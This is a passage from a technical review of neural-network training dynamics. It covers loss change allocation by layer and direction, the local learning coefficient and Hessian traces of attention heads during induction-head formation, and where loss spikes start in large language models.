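In the example, this average is (1 + 0.2 − 0.9)/6 = 0.05, and multiplying it by 1.9 gives exactly 0.095. For ResNet-20, the total error fell to 0.03%. When the error in a single step exceeded 0.001, Lan and colleagues divided the step into shorter pieces.

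The averaged gradient also includes cross-layer curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic over a step d, then

Aᵢ = gᵢdᵢ + ½ dᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdⱼ.

The credit therefore includes the interaction between two layers, split equally between them. But a layer's total doesn't show how much of it came from interactions.

The main obstacle is computing time, because each gradient must be computed over the whole training set. ResNet-20 has only 273,066 parameters, but the gradients for one step took 18 to 20 seconds on a single GPU. At that rate, 5,000 steps take at least 25 hours.

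Reusing the batch gradient that produced the step would be much faster, but it would bias the result. Plain SGD moves every parameter against its own batch gradient, so to first order every parameter would seem to lower the loss, even if the gradient were pure noise. A gradient from a separate batch avoids this bias but is still noisy.

### What the first measurements showed about layers

In the small image classifiers that Lan and colleagues studied, only 50% to 58% of the parameters with nonzero credit lowered the loss at an average step. Individual parameters also switched between lowering and raising the loss, largely because they oscillated. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Credit for one parameter at one step therefore carries little information, and sums over many parameters and steps are more informative.

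Some layers had negative credit even when it was summed over a whole run. The first and last layers of ResNet-20 raised the loss in total across ten runs, while all the others lowered it. In two simpler networks trained on handwritten digits, every layer lowered the loss.

Freezing the last layer of ResNet-20 at its random starting weights improved the final training loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because the neighbouring layers then reduced the loss by less. The last layer of AllCNN, another image classifier, also had negative total credit, but freezing it made the final loss worse, so a layer can have negative total credit and still need to train.

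Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer of ResNet-20 reacted too slowly. With the usual momentum of 0.9, each update relies on gradients that are about nine steps old on average. When they lowered the momentum of the last layer alone, its credit for reducing the loss rose almost linearly as the delay shrank, but neighbouring layers began to raise the loss. So a layer's credit depends on how quickly it reacts relative to other layers, as well as on what it learns.

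Layers also tended to learn at the same moments. In a three-layer network, Lan and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 strongest peaks in each layer's credit fell on the same steps in all three layers. When they analyzed each digit separately, an average of 9.4 peaks coincided, compared with 0.4 after they shifted the layers randomly by up to two steps. These peaks are far shorter than a transition, and Lan and colleagues caution that transformers may behave differently. Still, a peak in one layer's credit is poor evidence that a transition is located in that layer if the other layers peak at the same time.

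### Credit depends on the order of movement

The two-weight example, L = ½(1 − ab)², shows why credit isn't the same as cause. All the paths in this table lead from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the loss has fallen by 0.5:

| Path | Credit of a | Credit of b |
|---|---|---|
| b moves first, then a | 0.50 | 0 |
| b moves halfway, then both move to 1 at steady rates | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both move together | 0.25 | 0.25 |
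| a moves first, then b | 0 | 0.50 |

While a is zero, moving b from 0 to 1 leaves the loss at 0.5, so b gets no credit. Moving a from 0 to 1 then lowers the loss to zero, so a gets all the credit. The final network is the same in every row, and its zero loss depends on both weights.

Let a stand for a previous-token head and b for an induction head. Gradient descent on this loss alone wouldn't move a first, since a has no gradient while b is zero. In a language model, though, a previous-token head might form early because it helps with something else, such as predicting a word from the two before it. The head would get credit for that earlier improvement but almost none for the drop in loss when the induction head forms. If the previous-token head develops last, as in the backward order described in the previous section, it could get a large share of the credit for that drop.

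Widely spaced checkpoints make this worse. If we know only the weights before and after the transition, we have to integrate along the straight line between them, which gives each weight 0.25 regardless of which moved first. The credits still add up to exactly 0.5, so an accurate total doesn't show that the credit is divided correctly.

The four-loss comparison from the section on cross-layer curvature doesn't depend on the path. Here it gives 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, which assigns the whole drop to the pair.

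Trained language models depend on their previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of them from Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. The result was less specific in OLMoE, where removing random heads also cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both previous-token heads lowered the score of one induction head from 0.70 to 0.01. These experiments show which parts a trained circuit needs, regardless of how much credit those parts received for the fall in loss during training.

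### What researchers have measured in language models

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) applied LCA to translation models in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*. They approximated the gradient because computing it on the entire dataset at every update would have taken too long.

*A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions* (Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study to a head-by-head allocation. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers to translate, to fill in missing words or to predict the next word. In all three cases, the MLP matrices got far more credit than the attention matrices. Each MLP matrix has four times as many weights as each attention matrix, which could explain part of the gap. In the next-word model, MLP credit rose steadily with depth, while attention credit was highest in layer 1 and layers 6 to 10.

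Vázquez and colleagues also calculated how much of the fall in loss to credit to each head's query, key and value weights. Most heads in the same layer had similar totals, but the totals differed widely in a few layers, including layers 3 and 7 of the next-word model. These totals cover the whole run, so they can't show which heads lowered the loss during a particular transition. The study also didn't identify induction heads.

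The credit assigned to each component may also be biased. Vázquez and colleagues recorded it at every update in runs that took 48 hours on one graphics processor, which is too little time to compute full-data gradients on 1.9 million sentences. If they used the training batches instead, nearly every component would seem to help. This might be why, unlike Lan and colleagues, they found no layer that raised the loss overall. They suggest that differences in task, architecture and network size explain the discrepancy.

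Some credits are also puzzlingly large, reaching into the millions, while a model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.4 nats per token. Summing over tokens instead of averaging could explain some of this. I trust the broad contrast between MLP and attention weights more than the numbers.

### Dividing the loss by direction and example

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide the loss by direction instead of by parameter. A direction u is a fixed combination of weight changes that can involve every layer. For each example x, their method (POLCA) assigns to u the loss change

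(u · ∇L(x)) (u · Δθ) + ½ λ (u · Δθ)²,

where λ is an estimate of the example's curvature along u. The directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, collected at regular intervals during training. Kangaslahti and colleagues then group examples whose loss along a direction changed in similar ways.

The test model was a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1, and the ordinary loss curves didn't separate this skill from the rest. The table shows the highest share of carries in any group, and how many groups improved suddenly after step 1,000, by which point the overall loss had levelled off.

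| What the grouping uses | Highest share of carries | Groups with a late improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| LCA of single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 97% | 36% |

Random directions separated the carries almost as well as curvature did, so curvature helped most with finding late changes. The LCA comparison used only the 50 parameters with the largest final weights, so it doesn't test credit summed over heads or layers.

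In a three-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of cases with simple grammatical descriptions along 22 of the 26 directions that remained after filtering. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Both models were small, and Kangaslahti and colleagues note that computing Hessian directions and using frequent checkpoints may take too much computation in larger ones.

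Crediting directions in weight space suits circuits that span layers. In the two-weight example, if a and b rise together, the direction in which both rise gets all 0.5 of the credit. If one moves first, that direction gets 0.58, and the direction in which one rises while the other falls gets −0.08. The order matters much less than when we credit each weight separately. But the direction includes both layers, so its credit doesn't locate the transition in either one. We also can't simply divide the credit between the layers, because the formula multiplies one layer's gradient by the other layer's movement.

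Dividing the loss by example can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that gradients from different examples come to oppose one another, so that progress on some examples undoes progress on others. A head that strongly affects individual predictions can then have an average credit close to zero.

Induction heads also have opposite effects on different tokens. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the transition. The model became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had until then been followed by "Dursley". To follow induction heads with LCA, we would want to calculate credit separately for repeated patterns, broken patterns and other text.

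### Undoing the transition by removing a head

Olsson and colleagues used a different kind of attribution, which compares the effect of removing a head with the effect of the whole transition:

1. Take 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and record how the loss on each one changed between the start and the end of the transition.
2. Scale this list of changes to length 1. The result is the "before-and-after" vector.
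3. At any checkpoint, remove one head and record how the loss on each token changes.
4. Take the dot product of the two lists. A negative value means that removing the head partly reverses the transition.

Suppose the transition lowered the loss on one token by 0.8 and raised it on another by 0.6. If removing a head raises the first loss by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.3, the dot product of the two sets of changes is −0.5, so the removal undoes half of the transition's effect. If removing another head raises both losses by 0.3, the dot product is only −0.06. The dot product can therefore be used to distinguish heads that produce the change from heads whose removal just makes predictions worse. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues tested, induction heads had negative values.

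Unlike LCA, this attribution doesn't depend on the order in which the weights moved, and its values don't have to add up to the total change in loss. In the two-weight example at (1, 1), setting either weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5, so the two values add up to 1.0, twice the actual drop. Redundant heads make the sum too small, because removing one head has little effect if another can replace it.

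The published values also give previous-token heads too little weight. Olsson and colleagues ran the intact model, saved its attention patterns, and then removed a head's output while keeping later heads fixed to the saved patterns. A previous-token head contributes to induction mainly by changing where a later head attends, and this procedure does not measure that contribution. They fixed the patterns because a head's effect in a model without MLPs is then almost linear. They also ran full removals, which let later attention patterns change and so include this contribution.

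Removing a head can have an effect similar to reversing the transition, but this doesn't prove that the head took part in it. In a six-layer model without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found this effect for a head that wasn't an induction head and developed only in the later half of training. They could not explain it.

Comparing LCA with full removals could help separate these cases. If a head gets little credit during the drop but removing it afterwards has a large effect, it may have formed before the drop or taken on its role after it. Its credit and attention pattern at earlier and later checkpoints would show which.

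## Do statistics of single heads show where and when induction heads form?

Statistics of single heads show this to some extent. In a transformer with 16 heads, one statistic computed for each head identified both induction heads and showed that they formed several thousand training steps apart. The Hessian trace of the same heads clearly identified only one of the two, and it was less reliable in the stages when the induction circuit formed. All of this evidence comes from one architecture with about 3 million parameters.

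### One small model, head by head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. It trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 sequences with 1,024 tokens each. In their notation, 1:7 is the last head of the second layer, because counting starts at zero. They sorted the heads by where each one attended and which predictions got worse without it:

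- Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads.
- Head 0:5 is a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to its own position.
- Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads.
- The other eleven are multigram heads, which predict memorized phrases, including phrases with gaps such as "prevent … from".

Earlier work on the same model had divided its training into five stages:

| Stage | Steps (approximate) | What the model learns |
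|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | longer memorized phrases |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,500 | induction heads |
| 5 | 17,500–50,000 | little that is new, as training converges |

The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the induction transition near step 1,400. They fitted it to models with at least 50 million parameters, and it evidently doesn't hold for a model this small.

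### The refined local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. Consider all weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than t, and let V(t) be their volume. For very small t,

λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)].

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the excess loss. A single weight u contributes ½ if the loss rises as u², ¼ if it rises as u⁴, and 0 if the loss doesn't depend on u. To compute the refined LLC (rLLC) of a head, researchers vary only that head's weights and freeze the rest. They can also compute it on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

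In the two-weight example, the rLLC of each weight is ½ at (1, 1). The LLC of the two weights together is also ½, because the loss depends only on their product. At (0, 0), moving either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, so both rLLCs are zero. Like a diagonal block of the Hessian, the rLLC of one head therefore omits effects on the loss that come only from changing two layers together.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Wang and colleagues estimate the rLLC by noisy sampling:

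1. Start from a checkpoint and freeze every weight outside the chosen head.
2. Take a small step down the gradient of the loss, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back toward the checkpoint. Repeat this 200 times, in four independent runs.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by a constant nβ, here 30.

If the loss near the checkpoint is exactly quadratic, this estimate has a simple relation to curvature. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that a direction with curvature μ then contributes

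½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ),

where γ is the strength of the pull. With the settings of Wang and colleagues, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, this gives:

| Curvature of a direction | Contribution to the Hessian trace | Contribution to the rLLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Each flat direction adds to the rLLC estimate roughly in proportion to its curvature, as it does to the trace. The contribution levels off at ½ for steep directions, so their total depends mainly on how many there are. For example, a head with one direction of curvature 1,000 and a head with 100 directions of curvature 10 have the same trace, but their rLLC estimates are about 0.5 and 30. This difference matters here because the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the whole model reached about 5,000 during training.

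### Heads of the same type follow similar curves

The rLLC curves of all heads started out alike and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with K-means, a standard clustering method, without using any information about what the heads do. In the second layer, the two induction heads consistently separated from the six multigram heads. The grouping was less clean in the first layer because the multigram head 0:0 tended to join the previous-token heads or form its own group.

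At the end of training, the induction heads had lower rLLCs than the multigram heads. Among the multigram heads, those that had memorized more phrases had higher rLLCs. Wang and colleagues interpret the rLLC as a measure of complexity, which fits these results because matching a repeated pattern is simpler than storing many phrases. Choosing the second-layer heads with the highest rLLCs would have missed both induction heads.

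The clustering is limited evidence because it uses only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, since the usual measures of cluster quality didn't work well with so few curves. Better evidence is that clusters fitted to one run also mostly sorted the heads of three further runs with different random starts. However, one previous-token head was labelled as a current-token head, and another run's current-token head did not stand out.

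### Head 1:7 forms before head 1:6

On ordinary text, the two induction heads ended training with almost identical rLLCs. Their rLLCs differed on code because it contains many repeated names and symbols. Both heads had higher rLLCs on code than the multigram heads in their layer, and head 1:6 had the highest. Removing head 1:6 mainly hurt predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

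The code curves also showed that the heads formed at different times. The curve for head 1:6 reached its inflection point and its peak several thousand steps later than the curve for head 1:7.

Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing one induction head's output with its average over the data, then measuring the advantage on late tokens that Olsson and colleagues had used. With 1:7 ablated, the remaining advantage, which should depend mainly on 1:6, appeared when the code curve of 1:6 peaked. Ablating 1:6 gave the matching result for 1:7. When the sampling varied the weights of both heads together, the turning point of their joint rLLC coincided with the end of the transition in the intact model.

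This is the best available evidence that a statistic of single heads can show when they form. The ablation measures behaviour, not the shape of the loss, so the method doesn't guarantee that the timings will agree. It also shows that the overall transition in this run was made up of two events, which a whole-model curve would have shown as one.

The peak marks the end of a head's formation, so it doesn't give advance warning. The order also comes from a single run. Of the three further runs, one formed two induction heads and the other two formed only one each.

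### Hessian traces of the same heads

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues computed the Hessian trace for the whole model and for each head over the same training run. They used Hutchinson's method with 50 random vectors and 100 data samples. The following table compares the two sets of curves.

| Part of the model | rLLC or LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | turns at the stage boundaries and mostly stops rising after stage 4 | marks the ends of stages 1 and 3, misses the end of stage 2, and keeps rising after stage 4 |
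| Previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 | similar curves | noisy plateaus that end when their link to the induction heads is strongest |
| Current-token head 0:5 | curve distinct from most other heads | stands out by its size |
| First-layer multigram heads | similar curves, except for 0:0 | shared peak near the end of stage 2 or 3 |
| Induction head 1:7 | separate from multigram heads | peaks later than the other heads of its layer |
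| Induction head 1:6 | separate from multigram heads | looks much like a multigram head, with an ambiguous second peak |

The traces therefore contain information about head types. Ranking the heads by trace at the end of training also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by rLLC. The two measures are unlikely to share errors, since the trace uses second derivatives at a single point and the rLLC uses losses and gradients at many points nearby.

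However, the traces do not reliably show where induction heads form. The rLLC and the trace rose and fell together in stages 1, 2 and 5 but less reliably in stages 3 and 4, when the induction circuit formed. A researcher with only the traces might have picked out 1:7 but would probably have overlooked 1:6. The traces also don't confirm that 1:7 formed first, because noise could have caused the second peak of 1:6. On code, where the rLLC was most informative, the traces were too noisy to interpret. Wang and colleagues call that result inconclusive because some earlier runs with less computation had produced cleaner curves.

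Ablation also gave a less distinct result for 1:6 than for 1:7, where the loss from removing the head rose clearly in stage 4. This may be because 1:7 could already handle many repeated patterns when 1:6 formed.

The comparison of whole-model curves somewhat favours the LLC, because researchers had located the stage boundaries partly by finding where the LLC levelled off or turned. The LLC therefore marks those boundaries almost by construction. The evidence from the staggered formation of heads 1:7 and 1:6 doesn't have this problem.

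There are several plausible reasons why the traces were harder to read:

- A few very steep directions can dominate a trace, while the rLLC estimate limits each direction to ½.
- A head's trace adds the curvature of its QK and VO weights. In the one-head example, outer-product QK curvature rose and fell during the transition, while VO curvature only rose. Their sum could easily look like a plateau.
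- The trace also includes the functional Hessian, which can be negative for QK weights and can cancel part of the rest.

Separate traces for each weight matrix, and for the outer-product and functional parts, would test the last two explanations.

### Fisher trace and Hessian rank

Wang and colleagues computed the Fisher trace only for the whole model. They applied the trace estimator to text generated by the model, using 30 samples and five random vectors. The curve had roughly the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because each checkpoint needed newly generated text. The similarity suggests that the functional Hessian didn't dominate the whole-model trace. Its contribution could still be large in individual heads, since positive and negative parts could cancel in the total.

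They also tried counting the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold. A fixed threshold of 500 gave a curve somewhat like the trace's, and a threshold that moved with the largest eigenvalue gave one they could not interpret. They consider both results inconclusive.

### What can go wrong with the sampling

The definition of the LLC assumes that the weights are at a minimum, and a model in the middle of a transition usually isn't. The estimate can be negative if sampling reaches a lower loss nearby. The true values for transformers are also unknown. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

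The estimate also has the scaling problem. In the q-k example from the section on scale, the true rLLC of each weight is ½, however the head divides the scale between them. For an exact sampler with the settings above, the estimates are 0.07 for both weights at q = k = 1, but 0.0007 for q and 0.47 for k at q = 10 and k = 0.1. The estimates depend on scale because the pull acts on the raw weights. Treating a head's weights as one component reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

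Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem when they applied the method to Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimates mostly measured how the loss rises beyond the quadratic approximation, a trend shared by the whole model. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent such large moves, the estimate reflected the pull instead of the loss. Nobody seems to have run this check on the 3-million-parameter model, so we don't know how local its rLLC curves are. The curves agree with the ablations, so they are useful even if they measure something other than the LLC.

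### Which text a head responds to

Later work by the same group looks at a head's effect on individual tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a head to a token as

χ = −Cov(change in the overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss).

The covariance is over small random changes to the head's weights. If changes that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, χ is negative and the head supports the prediction. If those changes tend to lower the token's loss, χ is positive and the head works against the prediction. Averaged over a kind of text, χ approximates how fast the head's rLLC would change if the training data contained slightly more of that text.

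Baker and colleagues arranged these values in a table with one row per token and one column per head, and looked for the main patterns of variation in each layer. One pattern, shared by nearly all heads, explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it distinguished heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in the first layer and 1:6 and 1:7 in the second. These are the induction circuit's heads plus the current-token head, and the corresponding heads stood out in all four runs.

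Unlike the trace or rLLC of a single head, this analysis can connect heads in different layers, because they respond to the same tokens. A human still has to recognize those tokens as induction patterns. The shares of variance are small, so a shared trend could easily hide the circuit.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the susceptibilities through training. Together with earlier measurements of the same model, they give this timeline:

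| Measurement | When it changes |
|---|---|
| How strongly the keys of the induction heads read from the previous-token heads | gradually from about step 2,000, with a sudden change of slope near step 8,500 |
| Average susceptibility to induction patterns | slowly from about step 2,000, and rapidly from some point before step 10,000 |
| Prefix-matching score and advantage on late tokens | mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500 |

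Both weight-based measurements changed thousands of steps before most of the change in behaviour. This fits the theories in which the parts of the circuit grow during a plateau. But the researchers already knew which heads and tokens to examine. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of LLC evidence in general in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They note that nobody has yet used such evidence to predict a transition before it happened.

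### Fisher traces in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues made the largest measurement of curvature by component, computing the Fisher trace of all 128 heads and 16 MLPs in Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints. The task was to choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, and the model learned it gradually and only in part. The study tests whether a component's curvature follows its importance on this task, so it doesn't cover the formation of induction heads.

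For each component, changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of removing that component. The median rank correlation was 0.51 after correcting for overall loss, weight scale and training step. Replacing the component's own removal effect with the typical effect across the model lowered the correlation only to 0.50. The Fisher trace is therefore much more informative about when the model was changing than about which component was responsible.

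Ji and colleagues divided each change in a component's Fisher trace among the weights before it, its own weights and the weights after it. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, while later weights accounted for 44% and earlier ones for 35%. A jump in one head's Fisher trace is therefore poor evidence that the head itself has changed, at least in this model.

A different curvature was much more specific to individual components. If we multiply a component's whole output by 1 + g, the second derivative with respect to g measures how sensitive the predictions are to the strength of that output. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component, and only 0.12 with the typical effect across the model. The agreement isn't surprising, because varying g slightly is close to a small ablation, but it makes the curvature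 a good candidate for tracking induction heads.

Redundancy also limited how well Fisher traces predicted the effects of removing heads. The summed traces of the eight first-layer heads had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate removal effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together. Results from synthetic text may not carry over to ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between LLC estimates and removal effects across components fell from 0.64 on the bracket strings to 0.16 in natural contexts.

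Repeating the study for induction heads would require a new training run, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, where the predicted transition falls.

### Does curvature change before an ability appears?

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared five possible early signs of a new ability. He trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and arithmetic. He counted a task as acquired once the model's accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints. The table gives the smallest model's results for eight combinations of task and difficulty, where the tasks are addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication.

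| Statistic, computed on each task | Part of the network | Changed before the ability appeared | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of representations | final-layer activations | 8 of 8 | clear fall and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | all weights | 8 of 8 | large swings between checkpoints |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | first 50,000 weights | 8 of 8 | noisy |
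| Effective rank of gradients | all weights | 3 of 8 | usually too late |
| LLC | all weights | no distinct event | early peak, then steady decline |

Billa concludes that only the effective rank of representations is reliable enough for monitoring. This statistic measures how many directions the activations use. For example, it is 2 if their variation is spread equally over two directions. The largest Hessian eigenvalue for modular arithmetic varied between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps, so an observer could hardly have recognized a meaningful change as it happened.

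The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the effective rank collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task. The hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so almost any early event would have come before the model learned them. Within the groups of easy and hard tasks, the effective rank didn't predict which task the model would learn first. Billa also left two-digit multiplication out of the count, though it would be a useful control because it was the one task the smallest model never learned.

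The same doubt applies to his result for Pythia-2.8B. The effective rank on logical-deduction questions reached its minimum at step 32, about 49,000 steps before the model began to answer them. That gap is too long to suggest that the two events are closely connected.

The curvature results also give little information about location. The Hessian eigenvalue covers the whole network, and the gradient covariance covers mainly the embeddings and early layers. Billa computed the effective rank for each layer and found that it fell most near the output in all 32 comparisons. Because this pattern is the same for every task, it can't show where a particular ability forms. Freezing layers gave inconsistent results.

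### How much evidence there is

The head-by-head evidence on induction heads comes from four training runs of one architecture, in which six induction heads formed. The Hessian traces cover two of those heads. The susceptibility studies use the same four runs, so they add a new method but no new models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a follow-up to those studies, notes that their results were established only in very small language models. The architecture also lacks the MLPs of a standard transformer. Ji and colleagues and Billa add larger models and other tasks, but neither followed the formation of induction heads.

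### Can gradual changes in many heads add up to a sharp transition?

Barez and colleagues raise a more general objection to looking for a transition in single heads. A sharp change in the whole model may be the sum of gradual changes in many heads. They cite Singh and colleagues' finding that the contributions of several induction heads are largely additive.

Adding the heads' contributions can't produce this sharpness by itself, because if every contribution only grows, the sum can't rise faster, relative to its final size, than the fastest of them. Something nonlinear has to come between the heads and the measured result. Suppose ten heads together steadily raise the logit of the right token relative to a single wrong one, from −6 to +6 over 10,000 steps. The middle 80% of the change takes 8,000 steps for each head but only about 4,700 for the loss. The probability of the right token rises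 from 10% to 90% in about 3,700 steps, and accuracy jumps from zero to 100% in a single step. The objection is therefore strongest for transitions in accuracy and weaker for those in the loss.

The objection is partly right for the model of Wang and colleagues, because the overall transition lasted about 9,000 steps and combined two heads that formed at different times. But each of those heads had a clear turning point, and the other heads in their layer followed different curves. The link between the layers strengthened gradually, starting near step 2,000. A sixteen-head model can't show whether this still holds when dozens of heads contribute.

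Theory also allows for sharp changes in single heads. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a one-layer attention model whose heads must learn different hidden features of the data. In the limit of very large models and datasets, heads specialize at exact thresholds in the amount of training data and learn strong features before weak ones. The analysis used non-rigorous methods from physics, and simulations supported it.

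With too little data and weak regularization, the heads in this model diverged by fitting different noise, without learning any distinct feature. Diverging curves therefore aren't enough to show that heads have specialized. We also need a test of what each head does, such as the ablations that confirmed the order of 1:7 and 1:6.

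## Which layers do loss spikes in large language models start in?

Loss spikes can start in different layers. Many fast spikes seem to start in the embedding table or the layers just above it. Others may start when attention logits grow too large, and one slow kind starts in the output layer. The evidence is strongest for the output layer, because researchers could cause or prevent the failure by changing that layer alone.

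A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss, from which the run may or may not recover. It counts as a transition because the model's predictions change quickly, though usually for the worse. Knowing where a spike starts helps engineers choose a remedy, since they use different ones for the embedding, the attention heads and the output layer, and a remedy applied in the wrong place may have no effect.

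### How often large runs spike

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models counted the spikes in the training of six language models. The team measured how far the loss at each step was from its median over the preceding 1% of the run, in units of the usual fluctuation. A spike episode starts when the loss rises more than five units above the median and ends when it stays below two units for three steps. The counts include spikes in branches that the team discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint, so a spike that recurred on a second attempt counts twice.

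| Model | Steps | Spike episodes | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 600,000 | 67 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 33 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 267 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 109 | 62% | 11 |

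Size alone doesn't explain these counts, because the 7-billion-parameter model had far more episodes than the next two larger models. Most spikes in the largest model were short. Half of the phase 1 episodes that remained in its final history lasted four steps or fewer. But on a discarded branch, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

The same team's earlier 70-billion-parameter model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training. The team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference, because it decayed in K2-V2 and the 0.9-billion-parameter model but stayed at its peak in the other five. These counts show when spikes happen, but finding where they start requires measuring layers separately.

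### The embedding table and the first layers

*GLM-130B* (2022) describes more than 30 failed trial runs of a language model with 130 billion parameters. Training usually collapsed a few steps after a jump in the gradient norm, and the paper attributes most of these jumps to the embedding table. Early in training, the table's gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than that of other layers, and it fluctuated widely.

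Their remedy multiplies the embedding's gradient by α = 0.1 without changing the values that the network uses:

embedding = α · embedding + (1 − α) · fixed copy of embedding.

Gradients don't flow through the fixed copy. This removed most of the spikes in their tests. The final run still diverged three times late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped each time.

The success of this remedy is weaker evidence about where spikes start than it seems. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so multiplying the embedding gradient by a constant 0.1 hardly changes the embedding's own steps. The remedy could instead help through its effect on the other layers. The developers limited the total gradient norm to 1, so a huge embedding gradient shrinks the gradients of all other layers at that step. Scaling down the embedding gradient would reduce that shrinkage.

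*Spike No More* (2023) traces the problem to the size of the embeddings. In the first layers, normalization divides the backward signal by roughly the size of the embedding, so small embeddings allow large gradients. The researchers compared four versions of a language model:

| Version | Loss spikes |
|---|---|
| Standard | yes |
| Smaller embedding gradient | yes |
| Larger embeddings | no |
| Normalized embeddings | no |

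Models with 1.7 billion parameters spiked more often than those with 350 million, as the explanation predicts for wider models. Shrinking the gradient directly affects only the embedding table, while enlarging the embeddings also reduces the gradients of the layers just above it. The comparison therefore suggests that spikes start in the first layers as a group. It doesn't refute the GLM-130B result, which comes from a model about 75 times larger.

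Counting jumps in the gradient can also mislead. Over 1,000 training steps of a 60-million-parameter model, *SPAM* (2025) reports 0.73 jumps per weight in the embedding, 0.01 in attention, 0.006 in the MLPs, 0.0008 in the output layer and 109 in the normalization layers. Token frequency could explain much of the difference between the embedding and the output layer. A rare token's embedding has no gradient in most batches, so any appearance of the token looks like a jump. In the output layer, the softmax sends some gradient to every token's weights at every step.

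*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) tracks the gradient norm of each layer around two loss spikes in a 546-billion-parameter model. The earlier layers normally had gradients orders of magnitude smaller than the later ones. Just before the loss rose, the norms increased in the earlier layers and decreased in the rest. At the next step, the norms also jumped in the layers with the smallest gradients, and the loss began to climb.

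The explanation involves ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor that also slowed the stalled post-norm models described earlier. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ moves at 9% of normal speed, and one with a gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves at 91%. A layer with tiny gradients barely moves, so its gradients keep pointing the same way. When those gradients grow past ε, all the layer's weights start taking nearly full steps in the same directions. The researchers found signs of such persistent gradients in some layers of the larger models, but not in 7- and 30-billion-parameter models that never spiked.

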